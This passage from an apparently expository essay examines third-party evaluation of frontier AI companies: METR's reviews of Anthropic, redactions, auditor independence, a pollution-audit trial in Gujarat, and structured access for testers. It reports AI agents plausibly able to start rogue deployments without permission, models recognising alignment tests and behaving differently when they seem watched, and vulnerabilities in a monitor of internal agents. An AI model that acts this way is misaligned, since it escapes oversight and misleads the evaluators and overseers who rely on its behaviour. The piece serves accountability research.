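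METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers, to find out whether their accounts matched those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. By publication, METR had managed one interview, which showed no substantial inconsistency. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although the argument drew on them.

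METR agreed that the risk was low. Its reviewers had listed 17 minor and six significant problems in an earlier version, and nine minor and three significant ones remained in the last version. They thought Anthropic was overconfident that the model had not recognised its alignment tests as tests. They judged the redactions small and reasonable. At their suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some of the redacted material, in which it disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing.

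Anthropic had the right to check METR's text before publication and changed nothing. When METR announced the review, it warned that it had assumed many of the company's answers were in good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game them. This puts the review far below AAL-4 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues.

METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear in Anthropic's sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low, based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and people are known to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one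 employee's missing answer as a negative one.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field supported that conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed without this extra evidence. That explanation is useful to outsiders, because a reader who sees only that METR agreed would miss that the company had not made its case. The February report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold them.

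### Four companies and a silent exit

In February and March 2026, METR tried a broader investigation, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, and then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

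METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

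None of the four companies could veto the public report, a condition METR called an improvement on earlier agreements. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the project for any reason without METR telling the public. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it marked.

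METR said it held back in some ways because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

If a company can leave an assessment without the public knowing, it can hide a bad verdict and try again, which makes a published good verdict weaker evidence. Suppose assessors reach the right verdict four times out of five. A company that deserves a favourable verdict is then four times as likely to get one (0.8) as a company that does not (0.2). Now suppose a company can go through up to three independent assessments and quietly abandon any that go badly. A deserving company gets at least one favourable verdict with probability 1 − 0.2³, or about 0.99, and an undeserving one with probability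 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, so the deserving company is now only about twice as likely to get one. Nothing suggests that any company has done this, but under the pilot's terms readers could not have found out. METR itself wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Reading a private document alongside its public version can reveal things that neither reveals alone. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in the private version, which METR read. There, the company's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

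The public sentence was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the uncertainty. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because a doubling has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy.

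METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, more than two months after Anthropic's report came out.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

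On the same day, METR published the investigation that had led to that review. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company is improving its models than it used to, and how much of the change is due to AI. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

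Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected. The evaluators worked from records and conversations, and neither asked for nor received the unreleased models. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion about that division, and it disclosed that the check had been dropped.

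Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In its main analysis, METR estimates an acceleration of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), meaning that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

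The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the calculation in other ways, such as by changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. The difference may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The ratio also depends heavily on *a*, so an unusually slow period before October 2025 would make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Many of the benchmarks have also become too easy to distinguish well between the newest models.

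The causes of the acceleration are harder to measure than its pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to write, and that with AI they now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run and may fail.

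Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment, far more than the narrow categories it had announced in October. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

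Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, conceded on social media that they made METR's work harder to check. METR neither endorsed nor rejected Anthropic's reason, but wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

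Earlier redactions were small by comparison. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the organisation's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was published without details of the assurance checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that removing these had no effect on the conclusions. By late 2026 evaluators were asking how fast a company was advancing and why, and the evidence on that is what its rivals would most like to have.

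### A verdict without most of its evidence

Boyle's readers could accept his account of an experiment without accepting his interpretation, whereas METR's readers in November got mostly the interpretation. This matters more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. METR's verdict is therefore an expert judgement rather than a report of something seen, and its team was not unanimous.

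Readers still learn that competent people with unusual access think the doubling is probably real. Anthropic did not pay these people and could not stop them from giving their overall verdict. Readers also know which parts of the argument depend on evidence they cannot see, because METR was free to tell them. There is also some reason to think METR did not simply find what it expected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

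The hidden evidence added more to some conclusions than to others. It seems to have added little precision to the estimate of the pace. The published calculations allow anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's overall judgement, which drew on all the evidence, was hardly narrower. Outsiders have much less evidence about causes and about the future. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for policy, and the material Anthropic removed includes the details of the bottlenecks.

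Outsiders can argue with the published part, and they have. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli disputes the 80%. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and some of the speed-up would then come from the extra computing power. In this model, doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, with labour contributing a factor of about 1.46 and computing power a factor of about 1.37. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. His argument concerns computing power for research in general, so METR's finding about training compute does not directly address it. Outsiders cannot tell whether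 METR's private evidence does.

METR's verdict also left open whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that, under the company's policy, the threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's baseline was instead the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted text. She judged from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had said that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared in a securities filing that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

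Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That is a reasonable guess, since METR called the hidden evidence the most informative, but informative evidence can also make a conclusion less certain. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and he wants Congress to obtain the full version.

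A verdict can also lose its qualifications as it spreads. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with a summary that says Anthropic is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". The summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3. Because the underlying evidence isn't public, a reader who doubts the claim can trace it only as far as METR's opinion.

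### Audits that comfort

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, is the best-known general criticism of auditing. It looked at Britain, where audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors rarely had time to examine the work itself, so they examined the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing the records that auditors wanted to see. Audits could become rituals that reassured everybody without establishing much about the work. When a scandal showed that an audit had failed, people usually asked for more audits.

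Parts of METR's procedure are open to this criticism. A company vouches for itself when it fills in an assurance checklist, and one interview does little to verify its answers. The phrase "independently reviewed by METR" might reassure many people who never learn that the review of Mythos 5.1 lasted ten business days or that METR found the February evidence inadequate.

But METR has published uncomfortable findings. It reported that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, that Anthropic had not supported one of its main conclusions, and that the company had understated its doubts about whether research had doubled in speed. METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a mistaken belief about its own training. Power's criticism applies best to audits with aims so vague that almost no finding could count against them. METR asked whether research had sped up twofold,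 and the answer could have been no. The assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues are another defence, because they require auditors to state how deep they went, but they would help only if readers understood that AAL-1 is the lowest level.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An accurate finding does little good if the company ignores it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that companies respond to evaluators' findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports, dated March 2023 to August 2026, from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

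They then narrowed these down to 211 unfavourable findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. They found none for 154 (86%). The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and binding government action in only one case.

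The best reply is that this measures public acknowledgement rather than action. A company that fixes a problem quietly, or without saying who found it, would be counted as not responding. Some responses also come before publication. Anthropic dealt with many of METR's objections to the 2025 pilot report while both documents were still drafts, although mostly by changing an argument rather than a model. Casper and colleagues claim only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

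Even when a company announces a fix, somebody has to check it. In 2026 METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and following up on them.

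### Too few evaluators

METR's November assessment took about 28 weeks of one person's work to examine the pace and causes of progress at a leading AI company. It did not cover biological weapons or hacking. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its other partners in pilot risk assessments, and it helps government bodies in Europe and the United States. Companies release new models every few months, so a model can easily be replaced before a thorough investigation of it is finished. Anthropic, for example, published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and had replaced the model by November.

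More people would help only if they had the right skills. Evaluators have to know how tests of AI models go wrong, including how a model might mislead its testers, and the people who know this best often work for the companies or could. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow fast without a loss of quality, which is hard in a field this young. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

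To divide the work, Anthropic uses SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, as well as METR. In October it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Firms like Accenture can supply more staff than METR can, and much of an audit is checking records, which does not require a specialist in AI risk. AI models can also do part of the analysis. METR used most of the free model access it received from Anthropic to analyse data, which saved time but meant relying on a tool supplied by the company it was examining.

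## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator can be independent of a company in some ways but not others. METR takes no money from Anthropic, for example, but its embedded team can work in Anthropic's offices only as long as Anthropic allows it. To judge how far to rely on an evaluator, outsiders need to know who pays it, who chose it, who sets the scope of its work, who can end its access, who can change its report, and who its staff live and work among.

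### Who pays and who chooses

In its October post, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its own deal with Accenture fits that definition badly. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

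Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, of any customer. It also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that Claude was dangerous could hurt its business. Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, and said it was paying because neither existed yet.

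METR's funding is less closely tied to AI companies. It comes from donations and, in small part, from a contract with the European AI Office. But METR accepts large amounts of free tokens from AI companies, which use these units to measure and sell the use of their models.

Anthropic chose both METR and Accenture. A company's power to choose its evaluator can affect the evaluator's independence even when the company doesn't pay for the evaluation. The company can pick an evaluator whose methods or temperament suit it, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable.

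### Who controls the work

When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August risk report for METR, they worked only from the document Anthropic had written. They could find flaws in the argument but could not search the company's records for facts it had left out. The evaluators who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic had a much wider scope, although the company could still refuse their requests.

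Control over the final text has varied just as much. Between September and November, Anthropic had the right to edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, to veto its review of the August risk report, and to redact anything non-public from its assessment of the pace of research. METR made small changes to the review after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter its conclusions. The terms for the embedded team leave Anthropic less control. Boero (2026) reported them in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, under a headline saying that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators.

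Readers can learn little about who controlled a review from the words "reviewed by METR", so METR prints the terms of each review at the top of the document.

Anthropic can also end METR's access. An evaluator may soften a report to be allowed back, even if it has secure funding and full control of the report's text.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how such arrangements affect honesty comes from factories in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and water leaving the plant, and reported to the state's pollution board. The system had safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant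 for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's cooperation. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a flat fee high enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks" on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

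Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took measurements at plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect anyone to check their work. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what was actually in the air and water under both systems.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid, and how much per audit | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
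| Auditors' readings of chimney dust that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of chimney dust that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under the limit" here means between 75% and 100% of it. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for chimney dust, while the back-checks showed that 59% did. Auditors probably skipped many measurements, because a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, far more than plants were paying.

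The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from more honest auditors signing up.

Six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had cut theirs the most. Duflo and colleagues think the owners cut pollution because they expected the board to receive accurate reports and act on them. The board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

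The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so they could not tell how much each part contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, and argue that the parts depended on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still invent the numbers, or take a side payment from the plant. Auditors known for leniency would still have attracted work if they had not been randomly assigned to plants.

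### What carries over to AI

The trial is strong evidence that an auditor's honesty depends on the working arrangement as well as on the person, and that formal rules do little while the client still hires and pays the auditor. Both points are relevant to Accenture's position at Anthropic. The researchers warn that their results may not hold in other industries or countries, and AI differs from Gujarat's factories in several ways.

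Many of the auditors in Gujarat made up data. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this, and their dependence on companies is more likely to affect which tests they choose and how they word their findings. METR has admitted that it left out some unflattering claims to protect its relations with companies. Fixed fees and random assignment might reduce that pressure, but the Gujarat trial did not measure these subtler effects.

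Random assignment also needs enough auditors who can do the same work. Gujarat had 42 firms working in the first year, but very few organisations can assess whether an AI company's research has sped up, and specialists in biological weapons cannot do that work.

A back-check needs an agreed measurement. Two technicians who sample the same chimney with the same instruments should get similar numbers. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, and companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Scored tests of dangerous capabilities are easier to check. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's hacking tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and time. If each test had an independent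 20% chance of being repeated, the second team would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of ten misreported tests. This would catch invented or careless results, but it would miss a weakness in the test itself, because both teams would use the same test.

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Companies could pay into it according to their size, and a body they did not control could hire the evaluators. But the fund alone would not reproduce the plants' response, which depended on a regulator with the power to close them.

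### The Forum's five conditions

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five parts:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and they disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No leading AI company owns or governs them, they do no other significant business with one, and no payment depends on what they find.

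2. Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff.

3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact text only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

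4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. The protections cover lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping.

5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, except where it would expose the data of customers or other third parties.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They signed in a personal capacity. Some of them work for evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, which would gain work and influence if companies accepted the conditions.

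Accenture appears to fail the first condition, because it has other significant business with Anthropic. METR does better on that condition, but in November Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, while the third condition allows removal only for certain reasons. A stricter contract might not have changed much, because Anthropic could have described much of what it removed as critical intellectual property.

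The fourth condition mentions lawsuits and funding, but METR has more to fear from losing access, since its money doesn't come from the companies it evaluates. A contract could reduce this risk by fixing the length of an assessment in advance and requiring a company that ends one early to publish its reason.

The signatories want conditions like these codified and enforced, and give the AEF-1 standard, a set of terms for evaluations, as an example. The early uses they name are an evaluation concerning mental health by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, METR's report on four AI companies, and SecureBio's working principles. Early use of the standard did not rule out weak terms, since any of the four companies could have quietly left the project that produced METR's report. The signatories accept that far more work is needed and do not want embedded evaluation to replace wider access for other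 researchers.

### The case against METR

Two days before the letter, Gyges (2026) published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered "No." Gyges was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI companies embed evaluators such as METR, much as regulators place supervisors in banks.

Gyges's main objection is personal closeness. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Accountants face stricter rules. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally count as conflicted, and a similar history between the accountant's boss and the company's managers would also matter. Gyges thinks METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably have to withdraw under those rules.

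Gyges thinks METR's funding is also less separate from the AI companies than it looks. Free tokens are worth money, since they are the companies' main product. The charity Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly ended its connection to Coefficient Giving, but it recently received $10 million from a programme the charity had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

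METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also send METR away, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors. Gyges fears that such a weak arrangement will be presented as oversight and used to delay real oversight.

The last of these points is the hardest to answer. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing, but it cannot fine the company, demand a document or stop a release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* includes an excerpt in which METR once said that it had not audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". It described its early work with those models as informal pilots.

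The evidence about money is weaker, because a chain of grants does not show that any donor influenced a finding. However, METR's ban on donations from companies' employees does not fully answer the complaint, because Gyges is worried about investors. On personal ties, METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Disclosure warns readers about a friendship but does not make it any less close. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. That would cost little compared with an eleven-week investigation, and it would give outsiders a better assessment of METR's friendships than METR's own.

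Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the terms for the embedded team and before METR's November assessment, in which METR reached a less comfortable conclusion about the pace of research than Anthropic had in its public risk report. The uncertainty was large enough that a captured evaluator could easily have justified a vaguer verdict. This single case is some evidence that friendship has not prevented unwelcome findings, though outsiders can't tell whether evaluators without such ties would have been harsher.

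### Colleagues and friends

Embedding evaluators in a company can create personal ties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and begin to find criticism difficult because the staff have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Even without a bribe, evaluators who share an office with capable, well-meaning staff may come to accept the staff's assumptions about which risks are serious.

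Chiodo and Edwards also distrust redaction. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to withhold material has already failed on safety. Edwards expects political and commercial interests to decide what is removed, although Amodei had promised that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable. The November assessment partly supports both the critics and Amodei, since Anthropic removed much of the evidence but left METR's verdict intact.

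The Gujarat trial offers little guidance on friendship. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. But the auditors in the trial spent only about three days a year at each plant, while METR's embedded staff may see the same people every day. Gujarat's three-year limit on an auditor's time with one plant had not prevented false reports, so rotating evaluators may not be enough. Rotation would at least stop them from spending whole careers among the people they assess.

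Keeping evaluators at a distance also has drawbacks. Chiodo himself says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. He also thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role, since otherwise some of the developers' work goes unexamined. People mostly learn to train and test the largest models by working at, or closely with, the companies that build them. A city has enough accountants to replace one who is married to a client, but an equally strict rule for AI evaluators could exclude many of the few people able to notice that a company's explanation is wrong.

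A mixed team is a reasonable compromise. People with inside experience can look for evidence and explain it, while others with no friends or career prospects at the company decide whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The outsiders would need enough technical knowledge to argue with the insiders, but would not need to have trained a large model.

### When two witnesses count as one

Several evaluators can be independent of a company and still all make the same mistake. Suppose two evaluators each miss a real danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they both miss it with probability

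0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

Now suppose they use the same method, and that for 18% of dangers it fails whoever applies it. Each evaluator's own slips account for the rest of the 20%, which means a slip in about 2.4% of the remaining cases. The chance that both miss the danger is then

0.18 + 0.82 × 0.024² ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

The second evaluator reduces the chance of missing a danger only from 20% to 18%, and ten more using the same method would leave it at about 18%. A worse evaluator with a different method would help much more. If it missed 40% of dangers, independently of the first, both would miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of dangers.

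Using more evaluators also produces more false alarms. If each of two independent evaluators wrongly reports a danger 10% of the time, at least one will do so 19% of the time. A company or government that acts on every warning has to accept the extra false alarms or pay for further tests to settle disagreements.

The Royal Society's witnesses all watched the same pump, so a leak would have misled them all. AI evaluators can be misled in the same way because they often share tests, ways of prompting a model, and information from the company. In Transformer, a critic of METR's best-known graph of AI progress rejected other benchmarks as support for the graph because they had "too many correlated sources of error".

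The model can also be a source of shared error. In August, Krywko reports, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. Two embedded teams using company accounts might therefore both see more cautious behavior than the public does, even if they had different funders and never spoke to each other. An evaluator using an ordinary customer account could help reveal the difference.

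Such a comparison requires at least two evaluators to examine the same question. The Forum's second condition asks for several organisations across a range of risks, but this could still leave only one evaluator for each risk, for example if SecureBio studied only biological weapons and METR only automated research. METR and Accenture could both assess whether Anthropic's models are aligned, and their agreement would be most informative if they designed their tests separately and recorded their conclusions before comparing them.

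## Structured access to unreleased models

Structured access lets outsiders run their own tests on a model while it stays on the company's computers and the company controls what the testers can do with it. They can try tests the company never thought of, whereas an auditor can confirm that the company ran the test it describes. When METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic in 2026, by contrast, its staff worked from records and interviews and never ran the unreleased models.

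### From GPT-3 to research access

Structured access began as a way to release AI products safely. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compared it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Its main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that approved customers could use over the internet but could not download. A company cannot take back a model's weights once it publishes them, but if it keeps them, it can set rules, watch for misuse and cut off users.

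Publishing only part of a model works badly. Because they worried about offensive replies, Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code it needed to produce text. People either could not use it or found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

Shevlane mentioned that structured access could also be used for research. An outside scientist could send the company a program for analysing the model, and the company could run it and return the results. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access researchers needed. They sorted access into five kinds: querying a model, training it further, inspecting its internal workings, changing them, and having background information such as the training data. Some researchers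 had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models, but queries were enough for many tests of ability at the time.

Bucknall and Trager recommended special research interfaces that would keep old versions of a model available and show users which version they were querying. Without these features, nobody can repeat a test properly. Even with them, testers have to trust the company about which model is answering, though secure hardware might one day be able to prove it.

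### Six steps of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three broad levels. With black-box access, testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internal calculations and permission to train it further, and white-box access lets testers see all of its internal workings. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives them more information worth stealing.

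The shallowest form of access is querying the finished product, as any customer can. This shows what an ordinary user can get the model to do with its filters in place. If testers fail to get a dangerous answer, they learn little about the model itself, because a filter may have blocked it. This access adds almost no security risk, although a rival that makes enough queries can train its own model on the answers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this.

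Testers can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and has its filters switched off to find out what the model would do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards or stolen its weights. This version would also help a dishonest tester, or anyone who stole a tester's password, to carry out a real attack.

The model's written reasoning helps testers find out whether it failed because it lacked the ability, refused, or held back on purpose. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deception in AI models. Apollo let the model understand that a high score might lead the company to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of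 these trials and in none of the comparison trials. Testers who saw only the answers would have been overly reassured. Companies guard this reasoning because rivals could train their own models on it.

Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, can better tell whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. A small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so an attacker with the weights could restore a suppressed ability. If the testers' training examples and methods leaked, they would help such an attacker.

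Charnock and colleagues include a smaller permission at the same level, which lets testers see the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of one). If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who sends 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate the rate directly by multiplying those of each token in the answer. This works only for the exact wording the tester supplies, and the model might give the same answer in many other wordings. The probabilities can also reveal the model's size and some of its design.

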